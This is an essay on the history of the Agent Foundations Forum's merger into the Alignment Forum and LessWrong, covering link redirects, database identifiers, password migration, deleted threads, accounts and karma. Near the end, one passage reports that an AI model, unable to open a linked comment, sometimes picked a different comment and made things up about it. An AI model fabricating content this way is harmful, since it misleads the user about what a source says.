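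### A forum for people who knew the background

Many early users of the Agent Foundations Forum came from a closed email group on decision theory, and others had written about the subject on LessWrong. Benya Fallenstein of MIRI opened the site with *Welcome!* in November 2014, before it had a name. Fallenstein wrote that LessWrong had hosted some discussions of this kind, but that the research had never been entirely on topic there.

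Fallenstein also hoped the forum would save time. MIRI had results that were easy to write down but hard to motivate for an outsider, as a stand-alone report had to do. On a forum whose readers shared the background, researchers could leave out most of the motivation. One of the results Fallenstein promised for the next two weeks concerned a version of UDT that chooses its actions by searching for proofs. For any decision theory, there is a "fair" problem on which it fails, but this version of UDT succeeds on any *provably* fair problem if it can search through long enough proofs. Members of the email group presumably knew why this result was worth having, which most other people would need explained.

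Anyone could read the forum from the start, but few people could post during its first months, when it was in private use. For the public opening in March 2015, the administrators planned an entry system modelled on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, whose founders had advised them. Anyone with a Facebook account could sign in and submit a link to something on another site. The public would see the link only after two members had clicked "Like". People who had linked to good work of their own would then get permission to write on the forum itself.

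In the 2015 LessWrong thread *New forum for MIRI research*, one commenter justified a separate site with a narrower focus by saying that academics who were pointed to LessWrong had wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory.

The forum was small but active. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, counted 139 top-level posts by MIRI researchers and their collaborators in the forum's first full year. Some of this work had no other public version, so losing the posts would have meant losing results as well as conversations. One example is Vanessa Kosoy's "optimal estimators", a large body of work on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Bourgon lists it as formally unpublished and directs readers to the forum for much of it.

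### Why the teams replaced it

The people running the two sites had been discussing a replacement for several months when Arnold wrote *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. He mentioned the old site's upkeep, its narrow scope, and a design that made it harder to bring in new researchers.

The complaint about maintenance is easy to believe, because Fallenstein had described the software as minimal and rough on the first day and invited readers to help with the code, and the 2015 notice credits only three people with writing it. By 2018 LessWrong had a full-time team. The entry system also supports what Arnold said about newcomers. A student with a half-formed idea had to publish it somewhere else first, then wait for two specialists to approve of the link.

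The complaint about scope dated from the forum's opening to the public. The rules at the time excluded recent advances in AI and machine learning, along with anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise. A commenter in the 2015 thread called this an ivory tower and refused to take part, arguing that theory and practice usually advance together and that a forum that ignored current systems would end up with theory nobody could use. The commenter gave the example of a recommendation engine that shows whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and said that working out how to make it respect its creators' values would do some good immediately and might teach researchers something about the larger problem.

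A researcher working with MIRI replied that small-scale work of that kind would be on topic, as would a post on whether deep learning can learn human values, but that a report on how well deep learning performs at standard tasks would not. The researcher defended starting from theory by arguing that the problem is easier if one assumes unlimited computing power, and that a solution found that way could be scaled down later. The organisers also softened the wording of the rules. The forum was therefore less narrow than it looked, but a machine-learning researcher would have had to read a long argument on another website to learn this.

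*Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) reports a survey from the Alignment Forum's 2018 beta, in which 34 early users rated types of post from 1 to 5 by how often they wanted to see them. Theoretical work of the sort done at MIRI or at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, scored 4.4, and machine-learning work of the sort done at OpenAI or DeepMind scored 4.2. These users had accepted an invitation to a broader forum, so they were not a neutral sample. Still, the gap would have been much wider if most of them had wanted only the old forum's subject.

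MIRI's plans may also have contributed to the merger, although neither announcement mentions them. According to its *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI increasingly kept its research results private from early 2017, and it had taken up new work that relied more on programming. It still published some research, including on the Alignment Forum, but a forum built around one organisation's agenda is harder to keep going when that organisation is publishing less.

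### The beta, the launch and the import

The beta began in July 2018, with a few administrators inviting members. The team copied over some LessWrong posts that seemed suitable and asked a few people to write new ones. MIRI's summer fellows programme was running around the same time, and its participants spent a day writing up their ideas and posted them all at once. One LessWrong reader asked whether the sudden increase in posts came from "the imports". It did not, as the old forum's posts seem to have arrived later.

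When Habryka announced the launch and the old forum's coming closure on 29 October, he wrote that the team had worked with MIRI to import all of the old forum's content and make sure every old address forwarded to the right page on the new site. He said contributors should already have received an email about importing their content, and anyone who had not could contact the team through the new site's chat window.

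The new address of one post suggests when the import took place. In *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform*, Hebbar later complained that links to agentfoundations.org no longer worked (the team repaired them), and someone replied with the correct address for a post called "Exploiting EDT". The post's identifier in that address, `5bd75cc58225bf0670374e7d`, has 24 characters, while the identifiers of LessWrong's own posts have 17. MongoDB, a common database program, uses the 24-character format for identifiers it generates itself. The first eight characters give the creation time in seconds since the start of 1970, written in base 16. Here they work out to 19:17 UTC on 29 October 2018. If that reading is right, the team loaded this post on launch day.

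Nobody seems to have published the number of posts and comments that moved. If the import was complete, it included at least the 139 posts that Bourgon counted, and probably many more, because his figure covers only one year and leaves out anyone unconnected with MIRI. At least some comments moved too, since the imported copy of *Welcome!* still has its two replies, one of which congratulates Fallenstein and the others on the new site's look. The team's 2021 figures of about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments cover what researchers had contributed since the Alignment Forum's launch, so they don't show how much was imported.

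It is also unclear whether authors could decline. An email about "the details of importing your content" might have asked for permission or only explained how to claim an account. Habryka's promise to import everything suggests that the team did not expect refusals, but he did not say what would happen if somebody objected. There seems to have been no vote like the one on LessWrong's future. The two teams settled the matter between them, which was simpler because MIRI owned one of the sites and nobody proposed closing the discussion altogether.

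### One post on two sites

The Alignment Forum shares its code and database with LessWrong, though it looks like a separate website. The team calls the link between them "cross-posting", but the shared database lets both sites display the same record without a second copy.

Suppose a member posts a proof on the Alignment Forum. It also appears automatically on LessWrong, marked as an Alignment Forum post. A graduate student who isn't a member finds a gap in the proof. The student's LessWrong account works on both sites, but only members can comment directly on the Alignment Forum, so the student points out the gap on LessWrong. At this stage, readers on the Alignment Forum can't see the comment.

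A member who finds the comment useful can promote it so that it appears on both sites. In the July version, only an administrator could do this. The student still owns the comment and can answer members who reply to it. Members can promote a whole LessWrong post in the same way. If members often promote the student's writing and give it enough karma, the system recommends the student to the moderators as a possible member.

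LessWrong shows two scores for each post, comment and user. The main one combines karma from both sites, and the second counts only karma from the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum shows only the second, so its readers can see what other researchers thought of a post without the general audience's votes mixed in.

In August 2021 the team began letting non-members submit posts and comments directly to the Alignment Forum. Each submission would appear on LessWrong immediately, and within three days reviewers would either accept it for the Alignment Forum or reject it with at least a sentence of explanation. This suggests that waiting for a member to notice good work on LessWrong had not been enough.

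### What changed for an old post

Because the Alignment Forum and LessWrong shared a database, posts imported to the Alignment Forum also appeared on LessWrong. In GreaterWrong's listing for 4 November 2014, *Welcome!* comes between a post with a score of −9 and the notice of a Brussels meetup on "Hell and existential risks". *Welcome!* explains why this research needed a home outside LessWrong, but it now looks as if it was published on LessWrong that day. A historian who relied on the listing could easily conclude that LessWrong's readers were following these technical discussions in 2014, when the discussions were on another site.

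The larger change was that any LessWrong user could comment on the imported posts, including people who had never heard of the problem under discussion. Fallenstein's colleagues had left the motivation out of their posts because the other members already knew it, and nobody had added it for the new readers. But someone who found a mistake in a 2015 proof no longer needed two Likes before the public could see the correction.

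To supply the missing background, the team launched the Alignment Forum with three new series of posts for newcomers, beginning with "Embedded Agency" by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. The series is linked to the old forum through the Agent Foundations agenda, which Garrabrant had reorganised into four problems in 2017. "Embedded Agency" presents these as parts of one larger problem, that of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. One reader who arrived in late 2021 started with the series because it was at the top of the list, found it a confusing way into the field, and came to appreciate it only later.

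### One hub or a separate space

The best argument for a separate technical site is that specialists can use their own shorthand and visiting academics do not have to sort through the rest of LessWrong. Arnold accepted much of this, saying in his announcement of the beta that alignment researchers had some needs that a "semi-private forum" would serve best.

But separation also leaves a small forum short of readers. One of the two commenters on *Welcome!* advised contributors not to lose heart if nobody seemed to be reading or responding, since mathematical proposals take a long time to digest. That is sensible advice, but contributors would have found it hard to know whether people were still digesting a post or had never read it. On a larger site, somebody is more likely to reply, and researchers can find help from another school of alignment without joining another forum.

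The researchers leaned slightly towards integration. In the beta survey, respondents rated whether the connection with LessWrong would make them contribute less or more, on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant no difference. The median answer was 3 and the mean was 3.7, with only one answer below 3. Members in the beta also asked for an easier way to find the LessWrong comments on their posts, which suggests that they didn't want to be isolated from LessWrong.

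More of the objections came from the LessWrong side. One user hated the new "status stratification", in which people approved by the moderators got a special symbol and kind of vote, and asked the team to at least hide it from everybody else. Another had no interest in technical AI research and wanted a way to hide the Alignment Forum's posts. Several complained that the summer fellows had posted too much at once. A filter would hide the unwanted posts but wouldn't resolve the complaint about status, because the Alignment Forum depends on some people's votes and comments counting for more there.

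Merging was probably the right decision for the old posts. Few people maintained their software, and they moved to a site with paid developers who had promised to keep their addresses working. It is less obvious that merging was right for the research. The new forum covers everything from mathematical models of agency to strategy, and of the three popular posts that the 2021 FAQ mentions, only "Embedded Agents" is close to the old forum's subject. The Alignment Forum did remain selective, like the old forum. In 2021 it had 50 to 100 full members, the same range as at its launch, and the team told professional alignment researchers that even very good work might not get them in. It still gives specialists a quieter place to talk, but agent foundations researchers now share it with everyone else in the field.

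## Whether old links still work

Habryka had promised that every old Agent Foundations Forum address would lead to the right page on the new site, which is a good standard for all the moves. A link works if it takes the reader to the item its maker was pointing at, even if the author has since edited that item. Links that now lead to the front page have failed, as have comment links that open only the post above the comment.

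Testing whether an old link opens the right page is stricter than the usual test, which is whether the server returns an error. A program can detect errors by itself, but to detect a wrong page it needs a record of what the right page was.

### Address formats

| Site | Path of a post | What a comment link adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 1.0 | `/lw/deg/less_wrong_product_service_recommendations/` | `6yry` at the end |
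| LessWrong 2.0, early 2018 | `/posts/vtZsEerABCjhtgizX/beta-first-impressions` | `#aamPf38rosSaiRw8s` at the end |
| LessWrong 2.0, later | `/posts/DMxe4XKXnjyMEAAGw/the-geometric-expectation` | `?commentId=yuRie8APN8ibFmRJD` at the end |
| Agent Foundations Forum | `/item?id=32` | a different number |

LessWrong 1.0 numbered its posts and, like Reddit, wrote the numbers in base 36, which uses the ten digits and then the 26 letters, so `a` is 10 and `z` is 35. Some codes look like ordinary numbers, such as `555`, which means 5 × 36² + 5 × 36 + 5, or 6,665. The code `deg` in the table is 13 × 36² + 14 × 36 + 16, or 17,368. Comments had their own numbers, and `6yry` is 325,006. The code is enough to identify the post, and the words of the title are there for human readers.

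On LessWrong 2.0, comments have 17-character codes just as posts do, and the format probably comes from the site's software. An early LessWrong guide for programmers names Vulcan as the new site's framework. Vulcan was built on Meteor, whose standard random identifiers have 17 characters. The codes have no order and no connection with the old numbers, so nobody can work out one from the other.

The change from a hash sign to `?commentId=` looks minor, but it matters for redirects. A browser does not send the server anything that comes after a hash sign. It asks for the page and then looks for the marked place itself. The server therefore can't tell which comment the reader wanted, and can't redirect to it. It does receive whatever follows a question mark. (The same may have happened to the comment links in the Sequences that led only to the post.)

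The Agent Foundations Forum used ordinary decimal numbers in its links. Posts and comments seem to have shared one series, so a link does not show which of the two it leads to. A reader with a dead LessWrong 1.0 link can search for the title words in it, such as "product service recommendations", but a forum link such as `item?id=32` contains no title.

### How a redirect finds the new page

Because nobody can calculate the new identifier from the old number, the import has to save the old number in each new record. A redirect can then look it up. For the comment link in the table, the server has to do roughly the following:

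1. Recognise the path as a LessWrong 1.0 address and pick out the two codes, `deg` and `6yry`.
2. Convert them to 17,368 and 325,006, if the records store them as ordinary numbers.
3. Search the posts for the one whose old number is 17,368, and read off its new identifier.
4. Search the comments in the same way for 325,006.
5. Build the new address from the two identifiers and send it to the browser with status code 301, which means "moved permanently". The browser then requests the new address.

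The alternative is a list that pairs each old path with its new one. The forum program Discourse has such a feature, called permalinks. A list is simple and easy to inspect, but LessWrong 1.0 had comments numbered above 300,000, and many comments had more than one valid address. A rule with a lookup covers all of them if the programmer has thought of every form an old address can take.

Without the saved numbers, even a reader who understands both formats can't repair a link by hand. In *How do you find old-style links to old forum posts?*, a thread on the forum of electronics company Arduino, someone explains that topics got new numbers when the forum moved, so putting the old topic number 85335 into a new-style address doesn't work. The web team had set up redirects for that move, but links in a still older format remained broken. LessWrong's archive has the same weakness wherever a post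 has moved more than once.

Comment links are harder to keep working than post links. They need a second lookup, and they fail if the import lost either the comment or its old number. They also depend on how the new site displays comments. LessWrong 1.0 could show one comment on its own page, from which a reader could move up to the comment it answered or down to the replies. The beta of LessWrong 2.0 instead opened the whole discussion and scrolled to the comment. In a long thread, the page might not have loaded the comment, so a reader could follow a correct redirect and still not find it. If the author had deleted the post, there might be no page to open.

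Netgate's forum for the pfSense firewall had the same trouble and left some old links broken. In *Find links to msg in a tread from old forum*, a user asked about links to single messages. The user was told that old links to threads worked but links to individual messages did not always, and that this was no great problem unless the thread was huge. The user then gave links into a thread of 1,200 posts, and was told that the information in it was old and that nobody was likely to spend time on the remaining redirects. That may be reasonable for technical support, where answers go out of date, but it would have been a poor policy for LessWrong, where people often link to a comment because it contains the argument they want to discuss.

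### Two faults in the beta

Around the time of the changeover in March 2018, a user went through a private notebook looking for links that the move might break. One of them led to a comment in a thread of product recommendations, which the user described as a single piece of advice, and a good one. Its path was the one in the table with `/r/discussion` in front:

`/r/discussion/lw/deg/less_wrong_product_service_recommendations/6yry`

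This link opened the comment on the old site, but the same path at lesserwrong.com produced a "not found" page. The `/r/` prefix came from Reddit, which puts it before the name of each section, and LessWrong 1.0 used it for the Discussion area. A rule written for paths that begin with `/lw/` would miss the longer form, which may explain the fault, but nobody confirmed this. The user thought the fault would affect many other sites that linked to particular comments and would hurt LessWrong's position in search results.

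A member of the team later noted that the link seemed to work after a recent patch by Habryka, but didn't specify whether it opened the right comment or only the right thread. The case is still encouraging, because a reader reported a whole class of broken links and the team could fix them with one change to the code. The traffic statistics that the team had relied on are good at finding popular posts, but they can overlook a link to a single comment, which may get two clicks a year and still matter a great deal to the person who relied on it.

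The same user had also noticed that the beta sent status code 200, which means success, for pages that did not exist, even for an invented address such as `/non-existing-page`. It should have sent 404, "not found", as the old site did. Human visitors could see that something was wrong, but programs that check links usually read only the code, so they would have reported dead links to LessWrong as working.

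The design of the new site probably explains this. LessWrong 2.0 used React, a library for building pages out of components, many of which run in the reader's browser. On such sites, the server often sends a general framework for the page, with code 200, before the site has checked whether there is anything to display. If LessWrong worked this way, the broken comment link probably returned 200 too, and the user called it a 404 because of the words on the screen.

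The team member who checked the comment link had not yet looked into the status codes, and it is unclear whether or when the team fixed them. No reader lost a page because of this fault, so it did less direct harm than the first, but it made other faults harder to find. In *Archiving URLs*, an essay on how to keep links working, Gwern argues that the first remedy is to learn about a broken link as soon as it breaks, while a copy may still exist to save.

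### A forum link that stopped halfway

In the third case, years after the Agent Foundations Forum's merger, Hebbar wrote that it was sad that links to agentfoundations.org no longer worked, because many posts on decision theory depended on them. A surprised member of the LessWrong team replied that he had definitely set up a redirect, and guessed that something had broken it in the previous few months.

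Another user then described exactly what happened to one link:

- The old address was `agentfoundations.org/item?id=32`.
- It redirected to `alignmentforum.org/item?id=32`, which did not exist.
- It should have gone on from there to the post "Exploiting EDT", at `alignmentforum.org/posts/5bd75cc58225bf0670374e7d/exploiting-edt`.

(EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome.)

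The redirect evidently had two stages. The first changed only the domain name, and it still worked. The second, which had to look up item 32 and find the post, had failed, so readers reached the right website but not the post. The post was intact the whole time, and anyone who knew its title could have found it.

The user who reported this typed the correct alignmentforum.org address, but LessWrong displayed it with lesswrong.com as the domain. Both addresses lead to the same record, so readers can still reach the post, but the change is confusing in a bug report about which domain a link leads to.

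According to an edit dated 14 October, with no year given, the links were working again, including links to comments. GreaterWrong's listing of Hebbar's posts dates the page to 24 November 2022, so the edit can't be earlier than October 2023. A copy of the page from before October 2025 already includes the edit, so it must be from 2023 or 2024. Hebbar also posted a question about EDT in May 2023, which makes 2023 slightly more likely. The repair therefore came almost five or almost six years after the merger.

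It is unclear how long the links had been dead, because "the last few months" was a guess by someone who had just heard about the problem. Nobody seems to have published the cause. The team had not noticed the failure, although it affected every link of this form that people had tried. The forum had few readers, mostly specialists, and many of the links were in posts that were already several years old.

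### The date inside an identifier

The long code in the address of "Exploiting EDT" dates the post's import to launch day. MongoDB, LessWrong 2.0's original database, creates a code in this format when a program adds a record without supplying an identifier. The first eight digits give the time, and the other sixteen distinguish records created in the same second.

The first eight digits here are `5bd75cc5`. In base 16, `b` is 11, `c` is 12 and `d` is 13, so the time since the start of 1970 is:

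5 × 16⁷ + 11 × 16⁶ + 13 × 16⁵ + 7 × 16⁴ + 5 × 16³ + 12 × 16² + 12 × 16 + 5 = 1,540,840,645 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is 17,833 days, 19 hours, 17 minutes and 25 seconds. Counted from the start of 1 January 1970, it gives 19:17:25 UTC on 29 October 2018, which was just after noon in Berkeley.

The evidence strongly suggests that the import created this identifier. Eight digits in base 16 can represent any moment in a span of about 136 years, or some 49,700 days, so they would be unlikely to match the launch day by chance if they did not record a time. The post cannot have been written on 29 October, because item 32 must be among the forum's earliest items and the forum had been running since 2014. The remaining explanation is that a program was copying old posts into the database that day, and MongoDB gave each one an identifier as it arrived.

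The time shows when the identifier was created, which may not be when the post became visible. The team could have prepared the records on another machine and copied them to the live site later. One identifier also can't show that the whole forum moved at once. Comparing identifiers from several posts would be an easy check, since those created in the same run should have identical or nearly identical first eight digits.

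Posts from LessWrong 1.0, such as "About Less Wrong", have the shorter codes. Probably the earlier import created its records through the site's own framework, or copied its style of identifier, while the program that imported the forum's posts wrote directly to the database. The difference doesn't affect readers, but it is useful to historians, because a 24-character code is a sign that a post may have come from the Agent Foundations Forum, whatever its date.

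### Why redirects need upkeep

An old link keeps redirecting only if somebody maintains several things. The owner has to renew the old domain each year. If agentfoundations.org lapsed, all of its links would fail together, and a stranger could buy the name. Links that begin with `https` also need a valid security certificate for the old domain, or the browser will show a warning before it reaches the redirect. The new site's code has to keep the redirect rule, and its database has to keep the old numbers.

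The LessWrong team has replaced most of this machinery since 2018. It has changed hosting companies at least twice, from Meteor Galaxy to Amazon and then to Vercel. *Recent database migration* announces that the team also moved posts, comments, tags and votes from MongoDB to Postgres. It lists two known faults, neither of which concerns links, in the comment counts and in the records of what each user had read.

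The discussion of that move mentions a problem that could affect old links. A database needs an index, a sorted list of values, to find a record quickly by its old number. MongoDB allows 64 indexes for each collection of records. LessWrong had reached the limit in one collection, and removing an index could take the site down. An index that serves only a few visitors a day is a tempting one to drop. There is no sign that the team dropped the index for the old numbers, and Postgres does not have the same limit. But supporting old links still takes resources that could go to current features, and few people notice when those links stop working.

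The move to Vercel, apparently in 2025, involved rewriting much of the code. *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)* asked readers to report anything odd, and they reported a missing chat button and posts that appeared twice on the front page. Nobody mentioned old links, which is mildly reassuring, but people who complain in such a thread are regular users, who mostly reach posts through the site itself. Someone who follows a dead link from an old essay on another website is unlikely to know the thread exists.

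A newer problem is that software can be blocked from opening links that work for people. In *Cam's Shortform*, Cam complained that LessWrong was blocking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from reading its posts. The complaint probably dates from late 2025 or 2026, since the page discusses AI models from mid-2025 and later. A team member explained that a bot had flooded the site the night before, and that he had already lifted the block.

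Another user then described a restriction that had lasted longer. A website's `robots.txt` file lists addresses that crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and other services, should not visit. LessWrong's file listed addresses with `?commentId=`, so when this user pasted a link to a comment into a conversation with an AI, the AI could not open it. Sometimes it searched for the page, picked a different comment and made things up based on it. The user had reported this three months earlier and had heard only that the bug team had the message.

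The team made the rule because each comment link displays the comment together with the post, so crawlers had been collecting many copies of the same text, and passages from other comments had turned up in search results. Google could still find most comments through the pages of their posts. This reasoning is fair for search engines, but it doesn't help someone who asks an AI about one comment and gets an answer about another, which is the kind of failure the strict definition is meant to cover.

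The EA Forum, which shared LessWrong's code for years, has had a related problem with its own rebuild. In the thread *EA Forum update*, apparently from 2026, a user could no longer cross-post to LessWrong and used an OpenAI model to investigate. According to its diagnosis, the server sent every request of a certain type to the new code unless the request was listed as belonging to the old code. The cross-posting request wasn't listed, so it got an ordinary web page instead of the data it needed. Switching the request back to the old code made it work, which supports the diagnosis.

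Redirects for old addresses are easy to leave off a list like that, because the people doing the rebuild rarely use them. A simple precaution would be to record a few dozen old addresses of every form with their correct destinations, and have a program follow them all after every change to the site. The program would compare destinations, so a misleading status code would not hide a broken redirect. It is unclear whether the LessWrong team has such a test, but `item?id=32` would be a good first entry.

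## Comments, accounts and karma

In early 2018 LessWrong 2.0 displayed a comment only on the page of its post. If the author had deleted the post, that page no longer existed, so readers could not see the comment even if a redirect correctly identified it. The comment's text, author, date and score were still in the database.

### Threads under deleted posts

On LessWrong 1.0, deleting a post removed its text and the author's name, but readers could still open the comments through their permalinks and follow the rest of the exchange. Readers could not do this on the new site. GreaterWrong still listed these comments on their writers' profiles, but the links to the posts led to an error page.

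The gap mattered mostly because of one early contributor, Roko, who had removed all his posts and comments. In a 2010 post, he had suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. The idea became notorious on other sites as Roko's basilisk. Some comments, including Yudkowsky's first reaction, were gone altogether, but many others still existed. In March 2018 a user wrote that these could correct many false popular beliefs about the affair. According to the user, they showed that people who had read the post thought it silly of Roko to raise such a contrived scenario.

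When a user reported the problem just before the changeover, a developer replied that he hadn't known about the old feature and that the team would restore it. Someone else, apparently also on the team, saw a case for leaving things as they were, because an author who deletes his whole history may want every trace of it gone, and the comments reveal a good deal about what he wrote. But they added that the team had promised voters existing links would keep working, and that keeping this promise was more important.

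The user who had reported the problem did not accept the case for leaving it, even if no promise had been made. The user argued that ordinary posts on LessWrong 1.0, unlike drafts and private blogs, had been public, and that it would be unfair to let an author wipe out other people's comments with one click. The user added that deletion already removed the author's name, and that much of the value of a long thread was in side discussions that had little to do with the post.

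That seems right for the comments, since they belong to the people who wrote them. But it protects authors less than it sounds, because comments sometimes mention the author's name, though the user thought this was rare. The basilisk idea is known by its author's name, so making the page anonymous doesn't protect the author.

The March discussion had been about other people's comments, but in August the team went further than either side had proposed and restored some of the deleted posts themselves. In *LW Update 2018-08-10* (2018), a developer reported that he had worked out how the old database stored some of these posts, and that people could open a number of them again, including one that many had requested. Restoring a post should also have given its comments a page to appear on. It is unclear whether the team first asked the people who wrote the posts. The repair covered only some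 deleted posts, and nobody seems to have published a list, so some threads may still be inaccessible.

### Missing polls and duplicate pages

The polls that a user had reported missing before the vote do not seem to have been restored. One was in a comment by marscolony in10years, who asked whether people wanted a Skype call or a private forum to discuss a troublemaker on the site. The comment now shows the tag `pollid:1160` in square brackets instead of the poll. LessWrong 1.0 probably stored only this tag in the comment and fetched the poll from another part of the database whenever it built the page. The import copied the comment unchanged, but the new site had no poll to put in place of the tag.

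The team may have restored some polls, but a general repair would have replaced this leftover tag. If the old site numbered its polls in order, there were at least 1,160 of them. Their results should still be in the team's private copies of the old database, so somebody could recover them.

In other cases the import produced two pages for the same post. While both sites were open, people who wanted to reach everyone posted on both, and the final import added the old site's version alongside the new one. The announcement of the changeover, for example, now has two pages dated one minute apart, one with 57 points and 14 comments and the other with 2 points and 2 comments. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who wrote often on both sites, published "Using lying to detect human values" on the new site on 15 March 2018 and posted a link to it on the old one four minutes later. LessWrong now lists both,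 although the second contains only a link to the first.

The two discussions of the vote on LessWrong's future are a more serious problem than an empty duplicate, because different people took part in them. Those who could not log in to the new site, or whose browsers could not run it, had to complain on the old one. A historian who finds only the new site's discussion will miss some of the people with the best reasons to object. The import could not easily have combined the two discussions, because it had no way to detect that they were about the same thing, but a link at the top of each page to the other would have been enough.

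### The accounts ending in "2"

The 2009 move changed some commenters' names as a side effect. Hanson's comments on Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts appear on LessWrong under the name Robin_Hanson2, and those of a frequent commenter called Hopefully Anonymous are under Hopefully_Anonymous2.

The blog had no LessWrong accounts to copy, so the import automatically created one for each commenter. komponisto2 explained this in a comment posted from one of these accounts, adding that anyone could claim theirs by requesting a password reset from LessWrong and following the instructions sent to the email address they had used on Overcoming Bias. A duplicate account apparently arose when that address differed from the one on the person's existing LessWrong account.

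The order of events in 2009 makes this plausible. Registration opened before the old posts arrived, according to a notice quoted in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, so many regulars had probably taken their usual names by then. The program could presumably attach old comments to an existing account if the email addresses matched. Otherwise it needed a new account with a different name, so it added a 2 to the old one.

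Some people's usernames therefore have no number. Daniel Franke's comments on a story that Yudkowsky serialised on Overcoming Bias shortly before LessWrong opened appear under his plain name. Either his addresses matched or nobody had taken the name yet.

Claiming an account let its owner log in to it but did not merge it with the owner's main account. Even komponisto2, whose owner had publicly claimed it, is still separate, as are Robin_Hanson2 and Hopefully_Anonymous2. There is no sign that the LessWrong 2.0 team ever merged such accounts. As a result, Hanson's main profile is missing most of what he said to Yudkowsky in 2008.

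There was a good reason not to merge the accounts automatically. Nothing seems to have stopped two people on Overcoming Bias from using the same name, so matching accounts by name alone could have credited someone with a stranger's comments. That risk largely disappears once someone has claimed an account with the old email address, and the team could have merged those accounts on request.

The text and dates of these comments survived well, but the comments can now appear in a different order. Overcoming Bias had no threads, so people answered one another by name. One of Hanson's comments reads, in full, "Yeah Michael, what Eliezer said." It makes sense directly below Michael's and Eliezer's remarks, but LessWrong can sort comments by score, which may separate the three. A reader has to sort by date to follow the conversation.

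In another comment, Hanson explains that Yudkowsky is building a new website and may promote some posts "there to here", meaning from the new website to Overcoming Bias. The comment is now on the new website, so a reader who doesn't know its history will get the direction backwards.

The move also let people reply to conversations that had ended years before. In 2007 Hopefully Anonymous suggested that societies might force randomly chosen people into medical experiments, because this could improve everyone's chances of good health. A LessWrong user called Regex later wrote a long reply arguing that such a draft would spread terror and that volunteers would do just as well, then added a note acknowledging that the comment was from 2007.

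### Getting back into an old account

The 2017 import attached LessWrong 1.0 comments to the right accounts, but users could not log in with their old passwords. Like most websites, LessWrong 1.0 stored hashes of passwords rather than the passwords themselves. A hash function turns a password into a string of characters that is very hard to turn back into the password. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. LessWrong 2.0 used a different hash function, so it could not check passwords directly against the old hashes.

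The team first tried to have everyone set a new password through an emailed link. This failed for anyone without a stored email address, which LessWrong 1.0 had not required. In the first days of the open beta, it also failed for some people who had one, because the team had set up its mail records incorrectly and strict spam filters rejected the messages.

The team had advised people to add an email address to their old account before the end of the beta. jjvt did so on 14 November 2017. But the new site used a copy of the database made before then, so when jjvt requested a password reset, the site displayed "User not found". Other users explained that the final import should fix this, but the import would happen only when the old site closed. jjvt pointed out that if anything went wrong after that, there would be no account left to report it from.

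During the week of the vote, Habryka found a way to make the old passwords work and asked for criticism of it in *Cryptography/Software Engineering Problem* (2018). The old passwords were hard to support because Meteor, the new site's software, hashes a password twice, once in the user's browser and again on the server. The server never receives the password as the user typed it, so it can't apply the old site's hash function to it.

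Write *p* for the password and *s* for the salt, a random string that the old site mixed in so that two people with the same password would have different hashes. The old database held *s* and the hash *h* = H(*p*, *s*), where H is the old function, SHA-1. The scheme works like this:

1. The team sets each old user's password on the new site to *h*, the old hash itself. Meteor hashes *h* twice more and stores the result.
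2. The user types *p*. The login fails, because the site expects *h*.
3. The server recognises an account from LessWrong 1.0 and sends the browser an error message containing *s*.
4. The browser calculates H(*p*, *s*), which equals *h*, and tries again with *h* as the password. This time the login succeeds.

Habryka was worried about step 3, which gives the salt to anyone who tries to log in under another person's name. This is fairly harmless, since a salt does not have to be secret. A commenter found a more serious weakness in step 4. The new site treats *h* itself as the password, so a thief with a stolen copy could log in by making small changes to the code in their own browser. On the old site, the thief would still have had to guess *p*.

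Another commenter objected that a safer scheme might be "inconvenient" to build on Meteor but not "impossible". The commenter suggested that if the team used this scheme anyway, it should force users to choose a new password as soon as they logged in. A thief who logged in and changed the password would lock out the real owner, who would probably complain. Habryka replied that changing Meteor's login code would be riskier than adding a step in front of it. He also thought that anyone who had stolen the old hashes had probably stolen users' other private data too, because the old database kept it all together. The new site would give a thief little more, since it had copied users' unpublished drafts but not their private messages.

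Habryka agreed to at least encourage new passwords, but the page for changing them did not work with the scheme. He had tested only the reset function, which had a separate fault that another user found by reading the site's code. When someone edited the email address on their account page, the site saved it in their profile but did not pass it to the part of Meteor that handles resets, so the reset function could not find the address even though it appeared on the page.

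The team confirmed that this affected imported users who had no address at the time of the import, and promised a fix before the changeover, but this did not help jjvt. After the old site had closed, jjvt logged in with the old password and found the email field empty, evidently because the final import had not carried over the address from November. jjvt filled in the field and asked for a reset, but got "User not found" again. GreaterWrong could not log jjvt in. It displayed the error message from step 3 and cleared the form, presumably because its developers had not yet added step 4.

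So people who remembered their old passwords could still log in, but those who had forgotten them needed a stored email address. Even with a working address, a reset could be confusing. In *How to reset my password*, a user who was already logged in clicked the reset button, was told the password had been reset, and found that the old one still seemed to work. Someone replied that this was a bug in the underlying framework and hard to fix, but that resets worked for people who were logged out.

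The team warned in *Alert: Running Final Migration (possible downtime)* that logging in through Google, Facebook or GitHub would create a new user instead of opening the old account. Someone asked whether the team would add a way to connect the two accounts, but got no reply on the notice. So a person could end up with three accounts, one each for Overcoming Bias, LessWrong 1.0 and the new site.

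### Karma and the weight of a vote

Karma mattered more on the new site than on the old one, because a user's total determined how much each of their votes counted. For a while the totals left out karma earned on LessWrong 1.0, so someone who had written there for years but skipped the beta had a weaker vote than a newcomer who had joined it.

Habryka eventually imported the old karma and apologised for taking so long. He kept the old formula of ten points per vote on a main-area post and one per vote on anything else. For example, a user with two main-area posts scored at 7 and 9 and a few comments at zero had 160 points.

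Keeping the formula left everyone's old total unchanged but gave the tenfold bonus a new effect. On LessWrong 1.0, the bonus rewarded people for writing full posts, and a high total brought few powers beyond permission to post. On the new site, the total also determines how much a user's votes count, so the bonus gives people who wrote posts more influence over how other people's writing is rated, though a good commenter is arguably as well placed to judge as a good essayist. The import also favoured people who had been popular in the old site's busiest years. One user proposed instead that karma fade with time, which would have favoured current participants.

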